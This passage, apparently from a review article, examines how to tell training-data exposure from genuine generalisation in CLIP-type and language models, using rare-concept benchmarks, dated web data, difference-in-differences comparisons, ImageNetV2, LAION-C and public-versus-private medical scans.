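| ViT-L/14, DataComp | 79.2% | 63.0% | 16.2 |
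| SO400M, Google's WebLI | 83.4% | 67.3% | 16.1 |
| ViT-H/14, DataComp-DFN | 83.4% | 71.9% | 11.5 |

Comparing accuracy on ImageNet and Let It Wag! doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because the datasets also differ in difficulty. Let It Wag! has fewer classes to choose from, which should make it easier, but many of them are similar birds, snakes and aircraft, which makes it harder. The paper doesn't include a reference model trained on plenty of examples of all 290 classes, which would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from difficulty.

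Comparing two models on the *same* test avoids that problem. The DataComp model beats the CommonPool model by only 2.8 points on ImageNet, but by 16.1 points on Let It Wag!. Both use the same image network, so the difference probably comes from their training data. So models with similar scores on a famous dataset can differ greatly in how well they recognize less common things. The better models have also narrowed the gap between the two tests, so the poor results on rare classes are not a fixed limit of this kind of training.

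Training on more varied data has a similar effect. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on collections of 1, 10 and 100 billion examples with the same amount of computation. For the largest model, going from 10 to 100 billion examples raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.7 points, from 74.4% to 75.1%. The same change added 5.4 points on Dollar Street, from 40.9% to 46.3%, where the task is to identify where in the world a household photograph comes from. The Dollar Street test isn't zero-shot, because it supplies ten labelled examples per class, but the contrast still suggests that the 10-billion-example collection already covered ImageNet's concepts well, but not less common material.

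Let It Wag! is still used to test rare concepts, for example in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026), which selects training data to improve performance on them. A newer benchmark, *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), goes further from the usual class lists. It tested 37 CLIP-type models released between 2021 and 2025 on 560 concepts, including fictional things, recent developments and objects from less familiar cultures. No model reached 80% on the full set of 30,752 images or 60% on a harder subset of 14,285. Newer models weren't consistently better. Average recognition on the full set was 73.6% for models from 2022, 62.9% for those from 2023 and 72.5% for those from 2025.

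For these percentages, a model "recognises" an image if the image's similarity to the correct name exceeds a threshold, which Luo and colleagues set for each model using images from four older datasets. A model could therefore fail on an image even if the correct name matched it better than any other, so the percentages aren't ordinary accuracies.

The harder subset also has a selection problem. Luo and colleagues chose its images because an original CLIP model scored them as a poor match for their assigned names. Some are probably difficult examples of the concept, but others may have the wrong name, since the researchers left in ordinary web-search errors when they checked the images by hand. About half of the images in the full set came from image generators, which may also depict unusual concepts incorrectly.

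The low scores show that near-perfect accuracy on dogs and dishes doesn't extend to every concept. But Luo and colleagues didn't count how often the 560 concepts occur in any model's training data, so we can't tell whether the models failed on these concepts because they were rare in training.

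## Can a dataset's release date separate exposure from generalisation?

A model can't have trained on a photograph taken after its training cutoff. This suggests a way to check for exposure without access to the training data, by comparing the model's accuracy on datasets from before and after the cutoff. If the high scores on Oxford Pets and Stanford Cars come from copies of the test images in the training data, the model should do worse on similar datasets that appeared too late for the crawl.

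Finding similar datasets is the hard part. Researchers often build a new dataset because models have become too good at the old ones, so newer datasets tend to be harder, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone. A dataset can also be new in one respect and old in another, so a steady score doesn't rule out exposure.

### Three dates that are easy to confuse

The dates when a dataset was published, its images were made and its classes originated can be decades apart. Each date rules out a different kind of exposure if it falls after the pretraining cutoff.

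| What is later than the cutoff | What the model can't have trained on | What it may still have trained on |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's publication | The dataset's own files, with its labels and list of classes | The same pictures on the pages they came from, perhaps with good captions |
| The making of the images | The test images, or copies of them | Other pictures of the same classes in the same style |
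| The origin of the classes | Pictures of the classes | Familiar things that appear in those pictures |

Suppose that in 2026 someone downloads 10,000 photographs that dog owners posted in 2015, labels them by breed and publishes them as a new test. The dataset is new to a model with a 2024 cutoff, but every picture could have been in the model's training data, with the breed in the caption. A high score could not come from memorising the dataset's files, but it would not show that the model can identify breeds in photographs it has never seen.

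The same thing happens with text. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, searched a sample of web pages for passages from six language benchmarks. They found matches for only 2–3% of the questions they compared, and most of these matches came from source pages such as WikiHow, not from published answer keys. A crawl that ended before a benchmark came out could still have collected such pages.

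The date the images were created is the useful one for detecting sample exposure, because images created after the pretraining data was collected can't be in it. ObjectNet and Hateful Memes meet this standard for CLIP, whose audit found no copies of either. But ObjectNet shows household objects that have long existed, so it can't test whether CLIP recognises new classes.

### CLIP on dated web images

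In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) dated 12.7 billion image-text pairs from CommonPool, a public web collection. They gave each pair the date of the first monthly snapshot of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, that contained it. They then used the dated pairs to build retrieval tests for each year from 2016 to 2022. The model has to find the right caption for an image, or the right image for a caption, among 4,000 randomly sampled pairs.

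OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data ended in 2020, scored about 8% lower on image-text pairs from 2021–2022 than OpenCLIP models with data up to 2022. On standard datasets such as ImageNet and its variants, they looked about equally robust, so tests on those datasets alone would not have shown that OpenAI's model was out of date.

The loss was concentrated in new subjects. The gap between the two groups widened a lot on captions that mention COVID-19, but was about the same for old and new Flickr pictures. On a separate test of ImageNet's classes, the average drop was about 1%, but the drop for motor vehicles was 4% according to the main text and 7% according to the appendix.

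So CLIP mostly lacked exposure to concepts that had appeared since 2020. If stored copies had been raising its accuracy on ordinary photographs, that accuracy should also have fallen on new Flickr pictures, but it did not. This agrees with the searches for duplicates, which found that copies add little to the overall score.

The 8% figure relies on dates that show when the crawler first found a pair, so a photograph from 2012 could count as new in 2021. Garg and colleagues compared these dates with the true upload dates of 10,000 Flickr images and found that the two correlate, but many old pictures could still be counted as new despite that correlation.

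The other problem is that the newer models may have trained on the test pairs. Some of them trained on DataComp, a filtered selection from CommonPool, which is also the source of the test pairs. Garg and colleagues removed the test pairs from their own models' training data, but they couldn't do this for models others had already trained. Part of the 8% could therefore come from the newer models having already seen the test pairs.

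Garg and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with their own models, training CLIP on successive years of data and testing each version on past, current and future years. In one of the largest runs, the right match came first 70.7% of the time for earlier years, 68.5% for the current year and 57.1% for later years. Accuracy fell by 11 points after the cutoff even though the training data contained none of the test pairs. Averaging explains some of this drop, because the figure for later years relies more on the earliest versions, which had trained the least. Still, accuracy can fall after the cutoff without any test images having leaked into the training data.

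The pictures in old classes change too. Garg and colleagues noticed that pictures for "mask" shifted from masquerade masks to surgical ones, and that newer pictures more often showed objects in real surroundings instead of on a white background. A class with an old name may therefore be partly new if its pictures are new.

### Television series that CLIP classified worst

In *TV100*, Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2024) went further and looked for classes that didn't exist before the cutoff. They listed television series released after 2021, searched Google for pictures of each one, and removed repeated and meaningless images by hand. This gave them about 800 series.

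Some of these recent series feature characters who have been famous for decades, such as Snoopy in *The Snoopy Show*. To remove such cases, Zhou and colleagues ranked the series by CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the pictures and kept the 100 with the lowest accuracy. They report that CLIP can't recognise any of the classes in the finished dataset.

Selection partly explains that result, because the worst eighth of any large set of classes will have a low score. OpenCLIP recognised none of ImageNet's pictures labelled "crane", so a dataset made from ImageNet's worst classes would also look as if the model had never encountered it. The average over all 800 series would be much more informative, but the paper gives results only for the selected 100.

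The selection suits the dataset's main purpose of studying how models learn unfamiliar classes. *MMKU-Bench* (2026) does something similar for multimodal models, adding facts from after the cutoff that the model didn't know. But we can't use either dataset to measure how much accuracy normally falls after a cutoff.

TV100 includes one useful control. CLIP's accuracy rose sharply after training on labelled pictures from the dataset, so the pictures contain enough information to tell the series apart. Its accuracy was low before this training because it had not connected the titles with the pictures. This shows what happens without concept exposure, but it isn't evidence about whether CLIP's training data contained the Oxford Pets test images.

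It's also unclear which cutoff applies. The paper quotes the ImageNet score of OpenAI's CLIP but describes the training data as LAION, which OpenCLIP uses. OpenAI's data ended in 2020, while the LAION collection the paper cites runs to 2022 and could include some of the earlier series.

The contrast with older datasets also depends on which one we choose. *Learning without Forgetting for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a related paper from the same group, reports that an OpenCLIP model got 81.9% on 100 classes from Food-101 but only 17.2% on 100 kinds of aircraft. A low score on new television series looks much less surprising beside the aircraft score than beside the food score.

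### Subtracting the drop of a reference model

We can check whether the newer dataset is harder by measuring how much accuracy drops from the older dataset to the newer one for a reference model that was exposed to neither. We then subtract that drop from the drop of the model we are testing for exposure.

Let *S* be the suspect model's accuracy and *R* the reference model's, each on the old and the new dataset. Let *U* be the accuracy the suspect would have had on the old dataset without exposure, and *g* the gain from exposure, so that *S*ₒₗ𝒹 = *U* + *g*. Then

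$$(S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{new}}) - (R_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{new}}) = g + \big[(U - S_{\text{new}}) - (R_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{new}})\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the difference between the drops the two models would have shown if neither had been exposed. If those drops are equal, the term is zero and the calculation gives *g*. Economists call this method difference-in-differences and the assumption of equal changes "parallel trends".

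Suppose the suspect model's accuracy falls from 96% to 84%, and the reference model's from 80% to 72%. The suspect loses 12 points and the reference 8, an excess drop of 4 points. But the suspect's error rate grows fourfold, from 4% to 16%, while the reference's grows only 1.4-fold, from 20% to 28%. The suspect therefore looks mildly suspicious if we compare points lost, but much more so if we compare growth in error rates.

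The gap comes from what we assume the two models have in common. We can assume that without exposure they would lose the same number of points, or that their errors would grow by the same factor, or that their odds of a correct answer would shrink by the same factor. (At 80% accuracy, the odds are 4 to 1.)

| What would change equally without exposure | Suspect's expected score on the old dataset | Implied gain from exposure |
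|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 92.0% | 4.0 points |
| Odds of a correct answer | 89.1% | 6.9 points |
| Error rate | 88.6% | 7.4 points |

When accuracy is near 100%, the choice between comparing points lost and comparing growth in errors can reverse the conclusion. If the suspect had scored 90% on the new dataset, it would have lost 6 points, 2 fewer than the reference, and exposure would appear to have lowered its score on the older dataset. But its errors would have grown 2.5-fold, against 1.4-fold for the reference, which would suggest that exposure had raised that score.

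Econometricians know this problem well. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that if two groups follow parallel trends on the original scale, they generally won't on a logarithmic one. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) shows that the scale is irrelevant only when a similar condition holds for the whole distribution of outcomes, not just the average.

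For model tests, a simpler option is to choose a reference model that matches the suspect's accuracy on the *new* dataset. If both score 84% on it, then under all three assumptions an unexposed suspect would also match the reference on the old dataset. If the reference scores 91% on the old dataset and the suspect 96%, the estimated gain is 5 points under all three. Matching avoids an arbitrary choice among the assumptions, but it doesn't guarantee that the same images in the old dataset are easy for both models.

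Small effects are still hard to detect. With 1,000 images in each dataset and scores like those in the first example, the standard error of the excess drop is about 2.3 points if we treat the four scores as independent. This comparison would therefore miss the effect of copies, which was estimated to be below one point on most datasets in the searches for duplicates.

*CleanScore* (2026) provides some evidence that this kind of subtraction can work. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on the published wording of 100 school maths problems and held back another 100. The extra training made the model about nine points worse in general, but this decline had no detectable effect on the difference between its scores on published and fresh versions of the held-back problems. The researchers knew which problems the model had trained on, but someone testing another developer's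 model usually doesn't.

### The shortage of reference models

A good reference model has to be unexposed to the dataset and about as capable as the model being tested. These requirements conflict because newer models are more capable but also more likely to have been trained on old datasets.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, had this problem when they tried to group language models by date. With 12 models and 11 benchmarks, they had no unexposed model for nine of the benchmarks. With 69 models they found a few, but these were old and weak. For one maths benchmark, the estimated effect of exposure was positive with one averaging method and negative with another.

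The estimate was stable only with a benchmark released in the middle of the models' date range, so that exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability. Oxford Pets and Food-101 can no longer be tested this way, because any web-trained model released before these datasets would be far too weak for a fair comparison.

The best solution would be to train the same model several times on data from different years. Researchers have done this for language models. Su and colleagues used eight models with the same design and training recipe, each trained on web pages from a single year between 2017 and 2024. Models from the years after a benchmark's release did not give higher probabilities to its correct answers than earlier models did, and three benchmarks with different release dates showed similar patterns across the years.

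Su and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling is too sparse to prove there was no leakage. Their models have only 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might memorise more. But the design is much better than comparing unrelated models, because their models differ in little apart from the training year.

A version of this exists for images too. Garg and colleagues trained CLIP on successive years of dated data, but their largest collection starts in 2014. Most of the classic datasets were already public by then, so the collection can't be used to train a model that predates them.

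### Before and after the cutoff in language models

The method has mostly been used on language models. In an early example, *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets. The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs and newer in the other 56. When the dataset was older, the models were significantly more likely to beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

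Li and Flanigan then looked at the 51 combinations in which the dataset was newer and they couldn't get the model to produce examples of the task. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of these. They concluded that many supposedly zero-shot results depended on examples of the task in the training data.

To control for difficulty, Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be hard for language models, and found that models trained on each dataset's own examples did about equally well on old and new datasets. This shows only that the newer tasks are no harder for models trained on examples. They might still be harder without examples, since they include judging statements from legal wills and finding metaphors in headlines, which are less familiar tasks than deciding whether a film review is positive. Li and Flanigan describe their method as having "high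 recall, but low precision", meaning it catches most contamination but also gives false alarms.

Their models date from 2020 to 2023 and were weak by current standards. Two 2026 studies on predicting values in tables had different results. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models classify table rows without labelled examples, comparing 24 classic datasets with 8 published after October 2024. For reference, it also tested TabPFN, a model from a family that learns from artificial tables, with 16 labelled examples per dataset.

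The scores below are the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.

| Model | Classic datasets | New datasets | Drop | Drop minus TabPFN's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.731 | 0.664 | 0.067 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.689 | 0.657 | 0.032 | −0.011 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.699 | 0.657 | 0.042 | −0.001 |
| TabPFN-3 Plus | 0.736 | 0.693 | 0.043 | – |

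Only GPT-4o-mini drops noticeably more than TabPFN, and even that excess is doubtful, because the paper's running text gives TabPFN a larger drop, from 0.772 to 0.695, which would eliminate it. Without TabPFN for comparison, the drops would look like contamination. Grushina and colleagues conclude that the new datasets are probably just harder.

The language models may still have trained on the classic tables. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found GPT-4 could write out the whole of two famous small datasets, Iris and Wine. A memorisation test by Grushina and colleagues flagged 2 of their 24 classic datasets as likely leaks. If exposure had raised the score on each of those two by 0.2, the average over all 24 would have risen by only 0.017, so an average over many datasets can easily hide a serious problem with a few of them.

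In the other study, accuracy held up on datasets released after the models' cutoffs. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, asked five language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to predict numbers in 20 scientific and technical datasets, six of which came out after the cutoffs of all five models. With 100 labelled examples, the language models did about as well as conventional machine-learning methods, both on the six new datasets and on the rest. With only five examples, they did better than the conventional methods, including on all six new datasets.

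Memorised datasets can't explain the models' success, but that success depended on examples. Without any, the models typically did worse than always guessing the average. Three of the new datasets also use June 2026 records from services that had been running for years, so the study is good evidence that models can generalise to new records, but weaker evidence about new subjects.

### When accuracy doesn't fall

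Steady accuracy across the cutoff doesn't prove that a model wasn't exposed, as Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) show in *Test of Time*. They collected maths and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025 and had a language model turn their theorems into 1,643 multi-step questions. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from after their cutoffs.

When the questions were instead abstracts with words blanked out, accuracy usually fell after the cutoff. On one set of papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 45.1% to 41.5% and Llama 3.1 405B from 48.1% to 42.9%. On papers the researchers had collected themselves, the drops were smaller, between 0.7 and 2.3 points. They also took programming problems on which earlier work had found a clear drop and reworded them so that the same solutions still worked. The drop mostly disappeared.

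To see why, Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open language model, and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the blanked-out abstracts but only 17.5% of the rewritten questions. Although the model had trained on all 40 papers, its answers to the rewritten questions drew on them much less directly.

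An image test usually presents the original picture, so in that respect it's closer to the blanked-out abstract. But if the pictures' web captions don't name the class, accuracy may stay level across the cutoff even though the model trained on every older picture.

New data can also serve as a baseline for recall instead of difficulty. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) had nine language models predict properties of molecules and measured how often a prediction that matched the first digit of the true value also matched the second. A model that had memorised the values should nearly always get the second digit right too. On a classic solubility dataset, 10.8% of predictions that matched the first digit also matched the second, compared with 9.3% on a dataset from after the cutoff. Both rates are close to the 10% expected by chance.

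The models' predictions were nevertheless fairly accurate for the old dataset, correlating at 0.78 with the true values, compared with 0.37 for the new one. The digits suggest that the models had learned something general about solubility, though approximate recall remains possible. Without the digits, one might have taken the drop in correlation as a sign of memorised answers. Image classification has no equivalent of the extra digits, since the answer is only a class name.

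### Cutoffs that are secret or keep moving

All of this assumes that we know the cutoff, which developers don't always disclose. A tester could estimate it from the month in which accuracy begins to fall, but then using the same fall as evidence of exposure would be circular. The release date of a fixed version of the model is a safer limit, because that version can't have been trained on anything that appeared later.

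That limit leaves very few datasets for testing recent models. Grushina and colleagues couldn't find enough datasets newer than GLM-4.7 Flash, so they warn that their "new" group may not be new to that model. The model's score still fell from 0.667 to 0.607, which is another sign that the group was harder. One response to this shortage is to keep adding new items to a collection.

A cutoff also gives only the latest date in the data, and the last few months before it may be thinly represented. Garg and colleagues found that a popular method of filtering web data, using existing CLIP models to pick good image-text pairs, keeps more of the old pairs than the new ones. Models trained on the filtered data did 6% better on standard tests but over 5% worse on time-stamped retrieval tests. More copies of a well-known dataset also appear every year. Exposure is therefore likely to decline gradually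 for datasets released closer to the cutoff, so comparing those released just before and just after it may show very little.

Developers can train a model on newer data without renaming it, which moves its cutoff. One of Li and Flanigan's datasets, about central-bank statements, was released after the training cutoff of the GPT-3 models they tested, yet later versions did suspiciously well on it. The dataset's creators had tested GPT-3 on it before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI used those queries to update the models. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), OpenAI warns in its GPT-5 documentation that live models may score differently than they did at launch.

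Later training can change the result of a before-and-after comparison even if it adds no test data. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), researchers leaked maths problems into a language model's pretraining data. The leak made little or no difference to accuracy straight after pretraining, but after further training the model with the leak scored higher than the one without it. A before-and-after comparison could therefore show no gap in an early version of a model and a clear gap in a later version with the same pretraining data.

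Testers also have to switch off web search, because it gives models access to material from after their training cutoffs. *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025) tested 17 multimodal models on pictures from news, videos and research papers published between April 2024 and May 2025. The models did badly on material from after their cutoffs, but search and other tools improved their scores by an average of 327%.

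## What do newly collected and held-back test sets add?

Researchers can build a held-out collection, a test set that a model's training data could not have contained, rather than wait for a dataset that postdates the model's cutoff. If a model scores 95% on Oxford Pets and 94% on a held-out collection of similar pet photographs, memorised test images can't explain much of the Oxford Pets score. If it scores only 80% on the new photographs, it may have memorised the old ones, or the new ones may be harder.

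There are four main designs for such tests, and they rule out different kinds of exposure.

| Design | What it rules out | What the model may still have trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat an old dataset's collection procedure | Recall of the old test images and their labels | The new images, if they were already on the web; the same classes and styles |
| Keep a collection private | Sample exposure | The same classes and styles |
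| Exclude chosen classes from training | Concept exposure to those classes | The same styles; examples that the filter missed |
| Construct images unlike anything on the web | Domain exposure to the new style | The same classes; the original pictures, if the new ones are altered copies |

To find out whether copies of Oxford Pets in the pretraining data raised a score, we need new photographs of the *same* breeds in the same style. Testing on classes excluded from pretraining rules out more kinds of exposure, but it isn't always a better test, because CLIP will do badly on those classes however well it generalises to new photographs.

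Keeping test images private keeps copies of them out of pretraining data, but the data can still contain close look-alikes. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* describes a search for images from SLAKE, a public medical test, among 1.85 million figures from medical papers. The researchers inspected all 20 test images that their strictest check flagged. With at most one ambiguous exception, each match showed the same view of a different patient. A chest X-ray that has never left a hospital would probably have equally close look-alikes.

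Excluding material from training has a similar limit. Only the people who train the model can do it, as Kempf and colleagues did when they withheld sketches of certain classes from CLIP. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, examined the same idea in pathology, where developers try to keep test patients out of the training data. In one dataset, no test patient appeared in the training data, but all of them came from hospitals that also supplied training slides. Each hospital's staining and scanning leave traces in the images. A simple classifier could recognise the source hospital from a model's image features with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

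### ImageNetV2, a copy that turned out harder

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht et al. (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for photographs uploaded in roughly the same years, then asked paid workers to select the images that showed a given class from grids of 48 candidates. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

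"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" collected new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and used them to test image classifiers from about a decade of research. These classifiers were trained on the original datasets rather than on web crawls. Accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and weaker ones lost up to 15 points.

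If a web-trained model lost 11 points on a fresh copy of a famous test, many people would take it as proof of contamination. These models had hardly any test images in their training data, so the drop needs another explanation. Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. Let *A* be accuracy on a test set and *P* the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of images collected in the same way. Then

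$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{old}})}_{\text{tuning to the old test}} + \underbrace{(P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{(P_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{new}})}_{\text{sampling luck}}$$

With 10,000 images, luck accounts for about one point at most. Tuning was the popular suspicion, since researchers had been choosing models by their scores on the same images for years. But the newest models, which had had the most opportunity to benefit from this, lost slightly *less* than older ones. Across all the models, the relation was close to a straight line:

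$$A_{\text{new}} \approx 1.11 \times A_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

with both accuracies in percent. The order of the models also barely changed. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could have raised every model's old score by the same amount, which this comparison would miss.

The remaining possible explanation is a difference in difficulty. To test it, they built two more versions of the test set from the same pool of Flickr candidates, changing only how many workers had to agree that a picture showed the class.

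| How the researchers chose the images | Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match ImageNet's own selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected it | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-selected images per class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs of the same classes from the same source, but average accuracy is about 14 points higher on the easiest set than on the hardest. A tester who had built only the third set would have found no drop in accuracy.

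Workers selected ImageNet's original images 71% of the time, slightly less often than the images in the first version of the copy, so by that measure the copy should have been a little easier, not harder. Noise in the ratings may explain this. Only about ten workers judged each candidate, so some mediocre images scored high by luck and were selected. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the old and new images that models found hardest, so whatever makes the new images harder for models may not affect people.

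The straight line gives a rough baseline for web-trained models. If leaked validation images had raised a model's ImageNet score, its ImageNetV2 score should fall below the line. One of the CLIP models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained on LAION data scored 68.7% on ImageNet and 59.7% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 56.1%, so the model lost less accuracy than a conventional classifier would have. This is only modest evidence against a large effect from leaked images, because ImageNetV2's photographs had been on Flickr for years before anyone built CLIP, and a crawl could have collected pictures from both tests.

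### LAION-C, images meant to be new to the web

Another approach is to alter images in ways that a web crawl is unlikely to contain. ImageNet-C, an older test, adds noise, blur, fog and compression damage to ImageNet photographs. These distortions were new to models trained only on clean ImageNet pictures. But the web contains many blurry, badly compressed photographs, and web-trained models now do well on ImageNet-C.

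In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) reason that if a model solves a test almost perfectly, either it generalises very well or the test isn't really out-of-distribution for it. They add that if the same models score much lower on a second test, that test is probably further from their training data.

The second test applies six distortions, each at five intensities, to photographs from ImageNet's validation set. It groups 285 of ImageNet's classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog", "boat" and "tool", and uses 273 photographs from each broad class. This gives about 131,000 distorted images, and guessing would get 6.25% of them right.

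| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | Short, bent strokes of colour replace it | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | Blocks and colour channels shift sideways | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Squares become lighter and darker in turn | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
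| Geometric shapes | Circles, stars and squares cover it | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | Patches of other photographs cover it | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The best model overall was a version of EVA, a large image network, with 67.5% on LAION-C and 89.8% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. GPT-4o got 54.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, and a modern version of ResNet-50 19.9%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Most of the web-trained models were also fine-tuned on ImageNet's labelled examples, so most of the scores other than GPT-4o's and Gemini's aren't zero-shot.

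The human figures come from 19 students, who classified 11,400 images in a darkened booth. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Li and colleagues paid a bonus for high accuracy. They used different distortions in the practice rounds so that the students could not get used to the ones in the test.

The best models matched or beat the best people overall, but the comparison is uneven. Each student completed 600 trials covering two distortions, so the best person's average of 55.2% combines results from different people. Models did far better than people mainly when something covered the object or changed its brightness. At the highest intensity, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think models then use whatever background remains. Using the background, such as a strip of water around a boat, is useful but is a different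 skill from recognising the object itself.

### Are the low scores a sign of novelty or of difficulty?

A low score alone can't show that a test is out-of-distribution. Every model would fail a test made of completely black pictures, yet the web contains plenty of such pictures. Li and colleagues therefore need other support for the second half of their reasoning, that a harder test is further from the training data.

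The inference about exposure needs more support here because the test set was designed to be difficult. Li and colleagues started with a larger pool of distortions, found that models handled the simpler ones well, and chose the final six partly because they were challenging. They also set the highest intensity so that either people or a mid-sized vision model would do no better than guessing.

They also searched LAION for the distortions in ImageNet-C and easily found examples. Their checks don't include a similar search for mosaics or glitch art, although both exist online. They based the glitch effect on a public program for making such images.

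Second, they measured how far each test is from LAION with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This treats the embeddings of each image collection as a cloud of points, with a mean *μ* and a covariance matrix *Σ* that describes the cloud's spread and shape. The distance between two clouds is

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

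The distance between two datasets is zero if the means and covariances of their image embeddings match. Using a CLIP image network for the embeddings, Li and colleagues found a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

This shows that LAION-C is less typical of the web than ImageNet-C is, but not that the web lacks such pictures, because FID compares whole collections. If one image in a thousand in LAION-400M were a photo mosaic, the dataset would contain 400,000 mosaics, but they would hardly change the FID. A nearest-neighbour search, like the one Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran on sketches, would check for such pictures more directly.

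The best evidence of novelty comes from an experiment Li and colleagues ran to check whether the distortions had destroyed too much information for anyone to solve the test. They took a large CLIP model trained on two billion LAION images and trained it further on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the LAION-C distortions applied.

| Distortion | Before training on it | After | Gain |
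|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 35.4 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 42.4 |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 27.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 9.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 25.4 |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 42.8 |

Most of the test is solvable. At the highest intensity of vertical lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, which means the images still contained plenty of information that the model had not been using.

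The gains are also evidence about exposure, because the retrained model has definitely seen the distortions. If the original model had already trained on large numbers of similar images, training on more of them should have helped less. The large gains suggest that vertical lines and stickers were unfamiliar, while the checkerboard was either familiar or easy. But the retrained model may also have learned quirks of the program that makes the distortions. The same experiment on ImageNet-C would show how much a model gains from extra training on distortions that are common on the web.

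Two networks with almost equal ImageNet scores performed differently on LAION-C. The one pretrained on a large labelled version of ImageNet got 47.1%, while a CLIP network pretrained on LAION got 36.4%. CLIP's web pretraining gave it no advantage on these distortions. But the networks also differ in how finely they divide the image, so the gap may not be due to the training data alone.

None of this rules out sample exposure, because LAION-C uses ImageNet's validation photographs, and published searches have found between 70 and 2,281 of those in LAION-400M. A model might recognise a familiar photograph under light distortion. With so few photographs found, the effect on average accuracy must be small, but using private photographs would have avoided the problem.

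### The same models on public and private images

The most direct comparison is to test the same models on public and private images of the same kind, with the same questions. Medicine suits this test because hospitals have large image collections that they can't publish.

*An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses two groups of brain scans from the University of California, San Francisco. One group came from a public collection of brain tumour scans that the university had released, and the other had never left the hospital. The radiologists' reports for both groups were private, and the researchers used the same software to turn them into multiple-choice questions. A model might therefore have trained on the public scans, but not on these questions and answers.

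The researchers used two kinds of questions. On questions that a language model wrote from each report, there was no real gap between public and private scans. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.5% on public scans and 79.1% on private ones, and GPT-5.2 scored 74.5% and 76.0%. On questions based on a fixed checklist of findings, both models did much better on the public scans. The researchers also repeated every test with a blank image to see how much the models could answer from the text alone.

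| Model (checklist questions) | Public scan | Blank instead of public scan | Private scan | Blank instead of private scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% | 64.9% | 49.8% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.1% | 55.9% | 46.0% | 50.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | 46.9% | 46.7% | 47.8% | 45.5% |

The public advantage is 16.8 points for Claude and 19.1 for GPT-5.2. With blank images, it shrinks to 1.8 and 5.7 points. Easier question texts can therefore explain only a small part of the gap, and the remaining 15.0 and 13.4 points depend on the scans.

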